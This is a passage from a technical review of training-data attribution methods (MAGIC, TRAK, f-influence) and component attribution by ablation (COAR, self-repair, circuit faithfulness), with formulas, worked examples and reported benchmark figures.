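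$$s_{t+1}=h_t\Big(s_t,\ \sum_{i\in B_t}w_i\nabla\ell_i(s_t)\Big).$$

The method starts with $\Delta_T$, the sensitivity of the output to the final state. At each earlier step it computes two things:

$$\beta^{(t)}=\nabla_w\big(h_t^{\top}\Delta_{t+1}\big),\qquad \Delta_t=\nabla_{s_t}\big(h_t^{\top}\Delta_{t+1}\big).$$

The first is the effect of the weights through that step alone, and the second is the sensitivity passed back to the previous step. Summing the $\beta^{(t)}$ over all steps gives the scores.

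For the one-parameter model trained on A and then B, the output is the final parameter, so $\Delta_2=1$. At the second step the parameter is 0.5 and B's target is 3, so a full step moves it by 1.25. Raising B's weight by a small amount $\delta$ moves it by a further $1.25\,\delta$, so B's score is 1.25. The second step also halves any earlier change to the parameter, so $\Delta_1=0.5$. At the first step, raising A's weight by $\delta$ moves the parameter by $0.5\,\delta$, half of which survives, so A's score is 0.25.

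These scores correctly predict that removing only A would change the output from 1.75 to 1.5 and that removing only B would change it to 0.5. They predict 0.25 for removing both, but the true result is 0, because A's contribution depended on B coming after it. The derivatives are exact, but the prediction built from them is a linear approximation, which can miss such interactions.

The backward pass needs the state at every step, in reverse order. The REPLAY algorithm stores a few of the states and recomputes the others, so one test example takes several times as much computation as training did. MAGIC also requires that the model was trained with a smooth procedure, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivative only a little, and many standard procedures aren't smooth. Adam, a common update rule for language models, takes a square root whose slope becomes infinite at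 zero, so Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant inside the root. They also suggest training for a few hundred steps first and differentiating only from there on. This often makes the rest of the run smooth but leaves the data from the early steps without scores.

### How well MAGIC predicts

Ilyas and Engstrom first trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They retrained it with the same seed, leaving out a random 1% of the examples each time, and predicted the loss on 50 test images. MAGIC's average LDS was 0.96, while the existing methods reached about 0.25. Ilyas and Engstrom also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on roughly 300,000 examples of instructions and answers, again removing 1% at a time, and predicted the loss on 32 exam questions. MAGIC scored 0.97, and the other methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions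 were also the right size, which the LDS doesn't measure. The predictions of the two baselines, TRAK and EK-FAC (an influence function with an approximate Hessian), were so far off in size that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to show them on the same plot.

Later measurements mostly agree. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), which Ilyas also worked on, repeated the CIFAR-10 test with ten seeds, 500 test images and 300 retrained models, fixing the seed within each test and averaging the ten results. MAGIC's LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed, somewhat below the original figure. For a language model fine-tuned on short stories, it was 0.995. *Bergson* (2026) describes an open-source implementation that achieved scores comparable to the original ones when its developers fine-tuned GPT-2 and retrained it 400 times.

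MAGIC's predictions become less accurate as more training data is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the LDS declined over removals of up to 20%, and in the repeat on CIFAR-10 it was 0.78 with 5% removed. As in the one-parameter model, the straight-line approximation gets worse further from the full training set. How fast it gets worse depends on the task, since the score on the short stories was as high at 5% as at 1%. Ilyas and Engstrom's claim that MAGIC is in some sense optimal among linear predictors can hold only for small removals. For random halves of the data, a derivative at the full training set needn't match the average effects that Saunshi and colleagues proved to be best.

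MAGIC seems to suit short training runs, but attempts to use it on complete pretraining runs have so far given scores that don't predict the results of retraining.

### Were the baselines answering another question?

The gap between 0.96 and 0.25 is less decisive than it looks, because the test measured how well each method predicts one particular run, whereas TRAK usually averages over several models. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how averaging over tens of models makes gradient-based methods much better at predicting retraining, because it reduces the randomness of any one run. In a single-model test, that randomness is part of the correct answer, so averaging it away can only make the predictions worse.

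The formula for the noise ceiling shows how much this could matter. With a fixed seed, a run's response to each removal is the average response plus a deviation specific to that run. If $V_e$ is now the variance of that deviation, a perfect predictor of the average can reach a correlation of at most $\sqrt{V_g/(V_g+V_e)}$. The ratio under the root is also the correlation $r$ between the responses of two runs with different seeds, so the ceiling is $\sqrt r$ and can be estimated from two such runs.

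Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) measured such agreement in *MathaMAGICal*, using small language models trained from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. They used MAGIC to score blocks of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) over stretches of at most a few hundred training steps. On the larger of their two models, the scores predicted the results of retraining the same run very well, with a median LDS between 0.86 and 0.99 in each of four 100-step stretches. But on the smaller model, block rankings from runs with different seeds had a correlation of only 0.00 to 0.08. Correlations were similar, between −0.01 and 0.09, when the runs differed in batch size or optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters). The top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

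If $r$ is 0.08, a perfect predictor of the average would score about 0.28 on any one of those runs. This estimate is rough because it treats rank correlations between scores as correlations between responses. It also comes from small language models, so it doesn't apply to an image classifier, even though it is close to the baselines' 0.25 on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues computed exact scores for CIFAR-10 under ten seeds, and comparing those scores with each other would give a much better estimate of the maximum score there.

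The baselines may estimate a third quantity. EK-FAC works from the final parameters of one model, so it doesn't average over seeds. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, earlier research found that influence functions, as computed in practice, track a "proximal response" instead of the result of retraining. This is roughly how the finished model would shift if it were adjusted slightly to account for the missing example, without being retrained from scratch. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that approximate methods capture local changes to a model, while retraining without an example changes it more globally.

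The difference between predicting one model and predicting the average doesn't explain every failure. Lee and colleagues also scored each block by how closely its gradient matched that of the test problem, using the parameters of the run they were testing. These scores involved no averaging over seeds, yet their LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21, while MAGIC scored 0.57 to 0.99 on the same retrained models. So following the individual training steps does improve the predictions. Every method would need to be tested against both kinds of ground truth to show how much of MAGIC's lead on CIFAR-10 comes from following those steps and how much from the choice to predict one model or the average.

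MAGIC has the opposite difficulty when the question is about the average. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that a perfect single-model method can also predict the average perfectly if one applies it under many seeds and averages the forecasts, but a perfect method for the average can't be converted into one for a single model. If runs agree as little as those of Lee and colleagues ($r=0.08$), however, the scores from one run are a poor guide to the average, and one would need to average MAGIC's scores over about 35 seeds to reach a correlation of 0.87 with the average effect.

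Agreement between runs can be much higher. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) compared rankings of training tasks across seeds and checkpoints for models that make predictions from tabular data, and found agreement between 0.70 and 0.85, depending on the attribution method. However, the scores were approximate, with no exact scores to check them against, and a method can be stable because it misses whatever is peculiar to each run. The paper also notes that two methods can each be stable and still disagree about which tasks matter.

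### Predicting the whole spread of outcomes

The average leaves out some effects completely. In the one-parameter model, training on both examples gives 1.75 or 1.25, depending on the order, and training without A always gives 1.5. Removing A eliminates the variation due to order but doesn't change the average, so a test based on averages would rate A as irrelevant.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat training as drawing a model at random from a distribution, and define an example's influence as the difference between the distributions of outputs with and without that example. The user can choose how to measure the difference, for example by the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. In a small curve-fitting experiment, removing the example with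 the most influence by Wasserstein distance shifted the mean only modestly but made the prediction far more uncertain. A different example had the most influence on the mean. On images of handwritten digits, they also predicted which training examples could be removed to reduce the variance with little change to the mean, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

To make such forecasts without retraining on every altered dataset, they train several models on the full data and shift each one by its own estimated response to the removal. The shifted models serve as a sample of what retraining would produce. For testing, they propose versions of the LDS that compare changes in variance or in the whole distribution. They describe the ordinary LDS as the special case that compares only changes in the mean.

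They also proved that, as training continues with suitably shrinking steps, the derivative through the training run approaches the classical influence function, apart from a component along directions in which the loss is flat. The run must settle into a local minimum and several other conditions must hold, but the loss can have more than one minimum. In a regression task, the two sets of predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. This gives the classical formula a better justification than it had, but the justification doesn't extend to the baselines on CIFAR-10, where training lasted only 12 passes through the data and EK-FAC adds approximations of its own.

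*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya et al., 2025) starts from a choice between two suspect training examples. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points every time, while removing the second raises it by 1 point but only in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but no single ranking of the examples can suit every developer. A developer who will retrain once should probably remove the first, while one who will train 20 models and keep the best should remove the second, because there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 shows the larger gain.

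Panda and colleagues solve this by defining influence through a hypothesis test. Suppose a statistician sees a result from one training run, such as the loss on a test example, and has to decide whether the run's training data included a particular example. The easier the decision, the more influential that example. The statistician can wrongly conclude that the example was missing (with probability $\alpha$) or that it was present (with probability $\beta$). The lowest possible $\beta$ for each $\alpha$ forms a curve, which they call the example's f-influence.

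Curves can cross, so they don't always give a ranking. Panda and colleagues prove, however, that when training consists of many nearly identical steps, the curve approaches that of a simple standard problem: telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean $\mu$, both with variance 1. A single number then describes the influence (this $\mu$ is unrelated to the average output above):

$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

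where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. If the best test with $\alpha=5\%$ has $\beta=50\%$, then $\mu$ is 1.64. An example that no test can detect has $\mu=0$.

This restores a ranking, but the single number poorly describes the case that motivated the method. The second suspect example has a large effect in one run out of ten, so its effects don't follow such a bell-shaped distribution. Panda and colleagues also estimate $\mu$ from gradients at successive points of one run, using an auxiliary model to remove shared trends, and variation within a run may not match variation between seeds.

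They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model, after adding 50 biased examples about Joe Biden to its fine-tuning data. The top 20% of the method's ranking contained more than 60% of the biased examples, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities. The scores also varied 64% less on average across three seeds. Both results are useful for cleaning a dataset, but they tested whether the method could find planted examples, not whether it could predict the result of removing them.

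### Which question to ask

Someone who asks why a deployed classifier called this fox a dog is asking about one model, so single-model attribution fits the question. If the classifier said "dog" only because of the order in which it happened to see the training photographs, an average over other classifiers would hide that. Usually only the developer can carry out single-model attribution, because it requires the initial parameters, the exact order of the data and software that repeats the run exactly. If the person instead wants to know whether to retrain the classifier with a new seed and without certain photographs, the average is the relevant forecast.

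A developer choosing data for the next model also needs effects that hold across seeds. *DataMIL* (2025), a paper on selecting training data for robots, uses metagradients and reports that averaging them over repeated rounds of selection made the scores more reliable. Another option is to study the effects of larger groups of data. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the rankings of single blocks didn't carry over to other runs, but some patterns did. For instance, blocks of worked arithmetic examples were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When all the worked examples were removed, the retrained model solved none of 200 test problems under each of three seeds, compared with between 143 and 155 when the same number of blocks was removed at random.

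Many developers can afford to train a large model only once, so they will get one draw from the distribution of possible outcomes rather than its average. If any of those outcomes would be unacceptable, they need a forecast of the spread, which is also the hardest kind of forecast to check.

Component attribution mostly avoids this choice. Setting ten filters of the fox classifier to zero changes one trained model without any further training, so the result is about that model. Unless the ablation uses random values, repeating it gives the same output, and the noise ceiling is 1.

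But a component's average effect across runs is also hard to define. A training photograph is the same under every seed, whereas filter 12 in one run has no given counterpart in another. Swapping two filters in the same layer, along with their connections, doesn't even change the function the classifier computes. Averaging the effect of "filter 12" over several runs would therefore mix unrelated parts. To find out whether classifiers in general rely on a grass detector, a researcher first has to decide which filters in each run count as one, and the answer will depend on that decision.

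## Testing component attribution by switching parts off

Shah and colleagues explain one trained model at a time, so they don't need to match filters across training runs. Their method, component attribution via regression (COAR), adapts the datamodel experiment to model components. They switch off random subsets of a model's components instead of retraining it on random subsets of its data, so each measurement takes a single run of the altered model on the test example.

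### Fitting scores to random ablations

For one test example, COAR and its test work as follows.

1. Draw $m$ random subsets of the components, $C_1,\dots,C_m$, each containing the same share $\alpha$ of them.
2. For each subset, set the parameters of its components to zero, run the model on the example and record the output $f(C_j)$. For a classifier, this is the margin.
3. Fit one score $w_i$ per component, plus a constant $b$, by least squares:

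$$(w,b)=\arg\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(b+\sum_{i\notin C_j}w_i-f(C_j)\Big)^2$$

4. Forecast the output after any other ablation $C$ by adding up the scores of the components left on:

$$g(C)=b+\sum_{i\notin C}w_i$$

5. Draw new subsets, carry out those ablations too, and compute the Pearson correlation between forecasts and measured outputs. Repeat for many test examples and take the average.

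Shah and colleagues tested component attribution by switching off parts of three image classifiers. They treated each filter as a component in the ResNets and each row of a weight matrix as a component in the vision transformer (ViT), whose attention heads and other blocks are made of such matrices.

| Model | Training data | Components | Ablations used for the fit | Share ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
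| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 50,000 | 10% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 100,000 | 5% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 82,944 matrix rows | 200,000 | 5% |

On the ResNet-50 with 5% of the filters ablated, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured margins. The best of four alternatives, one-at-a-time ablation, reached 0.34. It switches off each filter alone and uses the change in output as that filter's score. The other three estimate importance from gradients. COAR also beat all four on the other two models. On CIFAR-10, COAR was fitted on ablations of 10% of the filters. Its correlation was 0.74 on new ablations of the same size, 0.70 when 12.5% of the filters were removed and 0.68 at 15%.

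A perfect forecast would score 1, so these correlations are easier to interpret than those for data attribution. A correlation of 0.74 means that the sums capture roughly 55% of the variation in the output. The CIFAR-10 fit used more than 20 ablations per filter, so errors in the fitted scores can explain only a small part of the remaining variation. Most of it must come from interactions between filters, which no sum can represent. The ResNet-50 fit used fewer than five ablations per filter, and more ablations might well have raised its correlation of 0.65.

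Language models gave similar results. When GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, predicted the words of short stories, the correlation was 0.89 with 1% of parts switched off, 0.85 with 2.5% (the share used for the fit) and 0.83 with 5%. This decline is expected if switching off fewer parts leaves less room for interactions. When Phi-2, a later Microsoft model, answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, the correlation was 0.66 at both 1% and 2.5%, and 0.58 at 5%.

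All the subsets are the same size, so the fit has the same limitation as the LDS. The fit determines how the filters' scores differ from each other, but not whether a particular filter's score is positive or negative.

Shah and colleagues' editing experiments supply some of the missing evidence about direction. They looked for filters with strongly negative scores on one misclassified photograph compared with other photographs, and set those filters to zero. Zeroing three filters changed the ResNet-50's answer for one image from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen", while the average margin on other images stayed the same. They could correct every misclassified image in the validation set this way, one at a time, with a median loss of 0.2% in accuracy. In another experiment, zeroing eight filters lowered accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left the other classes almost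 unaffected. The scores were therefore good enough for choosing an ablation with a desired effect, which is harder than ranking random ones. These experiments checked the direction of the effect but not whether its size matched the prediction.

### Why single ablations predict joint ablations badly

One-at-a-time ablation measures the effect of each component directly instead of inferring it from a regression. Its scores are exact for single ablations, but adding them up can give wrong predictions for ablating several components together.

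Suppose two filters in the fox classifier both detect grass. In one version of the classifier they back each other up, so that either is enough to raise the "dog" score by 1. In another version they work only together. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Change with A off | Change with B off | Sum of the two | Change with both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B back each other up | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
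| A and B work only together | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The sum is too small in the first case and too large in the second. These errors can accumulate, because ablating 5% of a ResNet-50's filters turns off 1,136 of them at once. If a filter contributes only when 20 other filters are all on, it can contribute in only 36% of such ablations. One-at-a-time ablation measures the filter's full effect in the intact network, whereas a regression on random ablations estimates its average effect, which is roughly 36% of the full effect. That average is right only for the share of filters ablated in the fit, which is one reason COAR's forecasts get worse as the share changes.

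Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write the effect of ablating a group $C$ as

$$f(\varnothing)-f(C)=\sum_{i\in C}\big[f(\varnothing)-f(\{i\})\big]+\sum_{T\subseteq C,\ |T|\ge 2}I(T),$$

where $f(\varnothing)$ is the output of the intact model and $I(T)$ is the interaction within each smaller group $T$. The first sum contains everything that single ablations measure. The second contains a term for every pair, every triple and so on, and single ablations reveal nothing about any of them.

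Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the second sum in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The output is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. Earlier researchers had traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated each head by replacing its values with those it takes on a sentence about other people. Ablating the 26 heads lowered the output by 4.75 and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44, a total of 6.19, but ablating all 144 together lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads therefore push the model towards the right name when the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong one when it is ablated.

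Adding up individual effects can also underestimate the joint effect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied the same behaviour by setting heads to zero. Three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output, yet ablating all three lowered the output by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found that the joint effect of ablating an attention head and a feed-forward layer differed noticeably from the sum of their separate effects.

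Gong and colleagues proved that, in an intact model, a perfect backup can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same single-ablation effect (zero) as an irrelevant component, so no score computed from those quantities can separate them. They instead ablate the main heads first and then measure how much the effect of each remaining head has grown. By this measure, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. When they first ablated other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, below chance. The method therefore requires already knowing which components to remove first.

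### Self-repair

Researchers often use the term self-repair for results in which other parts of a language model appear to compensate for an ablated part. If those parts really do compensate, the experimenter is measuring a model that has reorganised in response to the ablation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that in many cases a part that seems to switch on to compensate for an ablated one was already opposing it in the intact model, in proportion to its signal. Ablation removes the signal and therefore also the opposition to it. A complete ablation tests only one intervention strength, so it can't distinguish a part that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the signal. They therefore varied the strength of the intervention.

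They used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and pairs of statements that differ in one fact, one true and one false. In each model, one or two neurons (the core) carried more than half of the model's judgement of whether a statement was true. They set the core to a chosen dose $\lambda$, where $+1$ is its normal value for the statement, $-1$ is its value for the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between them. At each dose they measured how much another unit $r$, later in the model, contributed to the correct answer. They found that this contribution was close to a straight line:

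$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

A unit with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. It gives less support to the correct answer, or opposes it more, when the core's signal is stronger. Of the 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. One neuron in Google's Gemma-2-9B changed the output by −2.1 (against the correct answer) in the intact model and by +3.9 (toward it) when the core was strongly disturbed.

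Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses $+1$, 0 and $-1$ and then tested them at $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The median error was within 9% of each unit's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is a prediction test that varies the strength of an ablation instead of the choice of components. How well the weights connect the core to each unit also predicted the rank order of the slopes' sizes, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.82.

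The evidence covers one task and one word of output, and most of it concerns units that the researchers selected because their weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsehood. The test doses also lay between the fitted ones, where many smooth curves would look alike, and the line no longer fit beyond $-1$. In the name task on GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed the law, and all seven acted as counterweights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements of the same task are mixed. Ablating the name movers barely changed the effect of three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, but it increased another backup head's effect from 0.05 to 0.31.

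Ablating one part at a time misjudges a counterweight, just as it misjudges a backup that switches on. The Gemma neuron appears harmful when ablated alone but becomes helpful when the core is sufficiently disturbed, so adding their separate effects gives the wrong prediction for ablating both. Because a counterweight responds in proportion to the disturbance, a few measurements at different doses would be enough to forecast how its effect changes. Measurements below the threshold would not reveal a backup that switches on only above it.

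### Later methods and their tests

*ProxySPEX* (2025) goes further than COAR (2024) by fitting interactions between components too. It trains a set of decision trees on the results of random ablations, then extracts the most important interactions from the trees. The paper tested the method on attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with accuracy on history questions as the output, and used it to choose which heads to remove from three neighbouring layers at a time. The pruned models answered more questions correctly than models pruned with an additive regression or with the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in later layers.

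An additive fit can still be enough to find a few crucial heads, which is easier than predicting the effect of ablating an arbitrary combination. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) used one to find the five heads that matter most for arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating the five heads it found with 300 measurements hurt the model about as much as ablating five that ProxySPEX found with 500. The comparison put ProxySPEX at a disadvantage, because it searched only 96 of the 1,024 heads and normally uses 5,000 measurements.

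Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, object to COAR's assumption that effects add up, and replace the sum with a small neural network. They studied classifiers that identify the particle behind a spray of debris in a collider. On 10,000 unseen perturbations per spray, their predictor explained a median of 99% of the variation for the best classifier and 85% to 88% for a plainer one of the same depth. Although the title refers to components, they perturbed the particles in the input rather than parts of the model. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also applies the LDS to random ablations, but it ablates passages in a language model's input.

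*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) scores the strength of connections between components in five language models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compares these scores with the damage from ablating each component alone. The average rank correlations within layers were between 0.72 and 0.96. The five components tested in each layer were chosen to span the range of scores, which tends to give a higher correlation than a random sample.

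*reward-lens* (2026) examines models that score the quality of a chatbot's answers, and attributes the score to components by what each adds directly to it. These attributions hardly predicted what happened when the components were overwritten. Across six kinds of comparison between answers, no rank correlation was above 0.3 and three were negative. In one case, the last feed-forward layer had the largest attribution but almost no effect when overwritten, while the first had by far the largest effect. An early layer acts mostly through the layers after it, and attributions based on direct contributions do not count this indirect effect.

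None of these experiments repeats COAR's test, which switches off random groups of components and measures the correlation between predicted and actual results on unseen groups. We therefore can't tell from them whether anyone has improved on the correlation of 0.65 for the ResNet-50.

### Ablation is not removal

Removing a photograph from a training set leaves an ordinary, slightly smaller training set, but a network can't run without a filter in the same way, because the next layer still needs a number as input. Shah and colleagues point out that setting a component to zero shifts the network's activations away from their normal distribution rather than removing the component, and that component attribution predicts the result of that shift.

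Suppose a filter's output is between 4 and 6 on every ordinary photograph, and the next layer subtracts 5 before using it, so that layer normally works with values between −1 and 1. If the experimenter sets the filter's output to zero, the next layer works with −5, a value that never occurred in training. The effect on the model's output may then have little to do with what the filter detects. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and lists several common alternatives.

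| Ablation | Value that replaces the component's output | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing of the original output |
| Mean | Its average over a set of reference inputs | The usual level, without the variation between inputs |
| Resample | Its value on another input | A realistic value that carries the wrong information |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the model the lowest loss | Whatever constant does least damage |

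*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the difference between zero and mean ablation explicit. A head's output is its reference mean plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A head that always adds the same useful constant would therefore look vital under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation, and both results would be correct.

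None of the replacements guarantees a normal state. A component may never take its average value, and a realistic value from another photograph can conflict with what the rest of the network has computed about this one. The choice of replacement also affects the results. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the most important 0.1% of neurons for several kinds of task in a model with 32 billion parameters. For one kind of task, accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points with zeros and 6.2 with means. For another, it fell by 6.2 with zeros and 8.0 with means, so zero ablation isn't simply a stronger version of mean ablation.

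Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale shows how uneven the usual methods can be. If the core has activation $a(x)$ on a statement and $a(x')$ on its opposite, then setting it to $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{a(x)+a(x')-2v}{a(x')-a(x)}.$$

For a pair with activations of 3 and 1, setting the core to its dataset average, say 2.4, gives a dose of 0.4, which weakens the signal. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength. For another pair with activations of 3 and 2.8, the same two ablations give doses of −5 and −29, because the normal difference is so small. Averaging over both pairs therefore combines very different interventions under one name.

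The effect of switching off a component also depends on the inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), an ablation that made models spread their attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar kinds of data by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on unfamiliar kinds. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. A component that seems dispensable in testing may therefore matter after deployment. Each COAR score applies to a single input, so COAR can't predict a component's effect on a new photograph until someone repeats the ablations on it.

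### Scores that hold for one kind of ablation

If different ablations are different interventions, a score built for one shouldn't be expected to predict another. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested this in a model small enough to measure every effect. The model, flyvis, estimates motion in films, and its wiring follows a map of the fruit fly's visual system. It has 604 classes of connection between cell types. In ten trained versions of the model, Dhawan intervened on each class in turn, three times over, and recorded the relative change in the model's response.

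One intervention set the connection's strength to zero. Another replaced its signal with the average recorded during other films, which Dhawan calls a held-out mean. A gradient can estimate both effects without carrying them out, but the formulas differ. If $M$ is the model's response, $w$ the strength of the connection, $x$ the input to the receiving cells and $r$ the replacement signal, the estimates are

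$$\text{zero: }\ w\,\nabla_w M,\qquad\qquad \text{held-out mean: }\ w\,\nabla_w M-\langle\nabla_x M,\,r\rangle.$$

The extra term accounts for what the replacement signal puts back. This method is called first-order edge attribution patching. Dhawan compared it with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the ablated network to the intact one. The table gives each method's average rank correlation with the measured effects for the responses to a moving striped pattern and to a pattern whose contrast flips as it moves.

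| Method | Scores built for | Measured effects of | Moving stripes | Flipping contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | Zero | Zero | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Edge attribution patching | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Edge attribution patching | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Zero | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.12 | 0.01 |
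| Integrated gradients | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The same edge patching scores look excellent or nearly useless depending on which ablation experiment they are compared with. The gap was about as large (0.78 against 0.13) among the 100 or so most important connections, so the many connections with almost no effect don't explain it. Mismatched ablations made much less difference to finding the top connections. Of the 20 connections with the largest measured effects under mean replacement, the matched scores ranked about 13 in their top 20, and the mismatched scores about 10. The kind of ablation therefore matters much more to a researcher who wants to know how large an effect is than to one who only wants a shortlist.

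A badly chosen replacement can also supply the information that ablation is meant to remove. When Dhawan used the average signal from the film under test, a search found sets of typically four or five connections that seemed to reproduce the model's behaviour with everything else ablated. The search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, but in 13 of those the set contained no path from the light-sensitive cells to the output, so the averages were carrying the information about the film.

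These results cover one small architecture, and the table compares only single connections, so it doesn't test whether summing the scores predicts the effect of removing several connections together. Dhawan tested joint behaviour by keeping only the top-ranked connections and setting all the others to zero. Even when the connections were ranked by their measured individual effects, it took a median of 320 of the 604 to reproduce the model's responses on most test films.

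## What circuit faithfulness measures and where it misleads

In the last experiment, Dhawan kept some connections, set all the others to zero and checked whether the model still responded as before. Researchers usually test circuits the same way. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is thought to carry out a task, and it is faithful to the extent that the model behaves the same when everything else is ablated.

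To put a number on this, let $m$ measure how well the model does the task. For a language model it is usually the score for the right answer minus the score for a wrong one. Write $m(N)$ for the full network, $m(C)$ for the network with everything outside the circuit $C$ ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the network with everything ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define faithfulness as

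$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

A circuit that preserves nothing scores 0, and one that does exactly as well as the full network scores 1.

In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements on GPT-2 small, ablating all 144 attention heads lowered the output by 3.68, so $m(N)-m(\varnothing)=3.68$. Ablating the 118 heads outside the published 26-head circuit lowered it by 1.44, so the circuit's faithfulness is $(3.68-1.44)/3.68=0.61$.

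### One forecast per circuit

A circuit implies one prediction, that ablating everything outside it will leave the output at $m(N)$. The error is $(1-f)$ times the distance from $m(\varnothing)$ to $m(N)$, here $0.39\times 3.68=1.44$. COAR's scores, by contrast, can be used to predict the output under any ablation, and Shah and colleagues tested these predictions on a random sample of ablations.

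Testing a circuit means ablating everything outside it, so the scores of two different circuits measure the effects of different interventions. Many methods also search for the circuit that scores best under this kind of ablation, so the final test uses new prompts but not a new kind of intervention. The ablation is also extreme. Shah and colleagues switched off 5% or 10% of an image classifier's parts, whereas testing a circuit with 1% of a network's connections means ablating the other 99%.

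### Two scores that can disagree

The full network is perfectly faithful to itself, so a score has to take size into account. Mueller and colleagues therefore grade a method's whole ranking of connections (edges) instead of a single circuit. They keep the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges, measure the faithfulness each time, and join the points into a curve. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

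$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. CPR is suited to finding the parts of a model that help with a task, while CMD is suited to finding every part that affects performance, including those that make the model worse at the task.

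The scores diverge when a circuit does better than the full model, which can happen because ablation also removes parts of the model that work against the right answer. The table shows results for three invented rankings at the benchmark's ten circuit sizes.

| Ranking | $f$ at 0.1% to 5% | $f$ at 10%, 20% and 50% | $f$ at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
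| Overshoots | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.68 |
| Finds nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The overshooting ranking scores best on CPR, but on CMD it does almost as badly as the ranking that finds nothing. Circuit sizes up to 5% hardly affect either score because they cover only a twentieth of the horizontal axis.

Mueller and colleagues tested language models with between about 0.1 and 8 billion parameters on the name task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt has an altered version, usually with a different answer, and the ablated edges carry the values they have on the altered prompt. These are some of the CMD scores on the name task:

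| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 (0.5B) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Measured effect of each edge alone | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | 0.03 | 0.02 |
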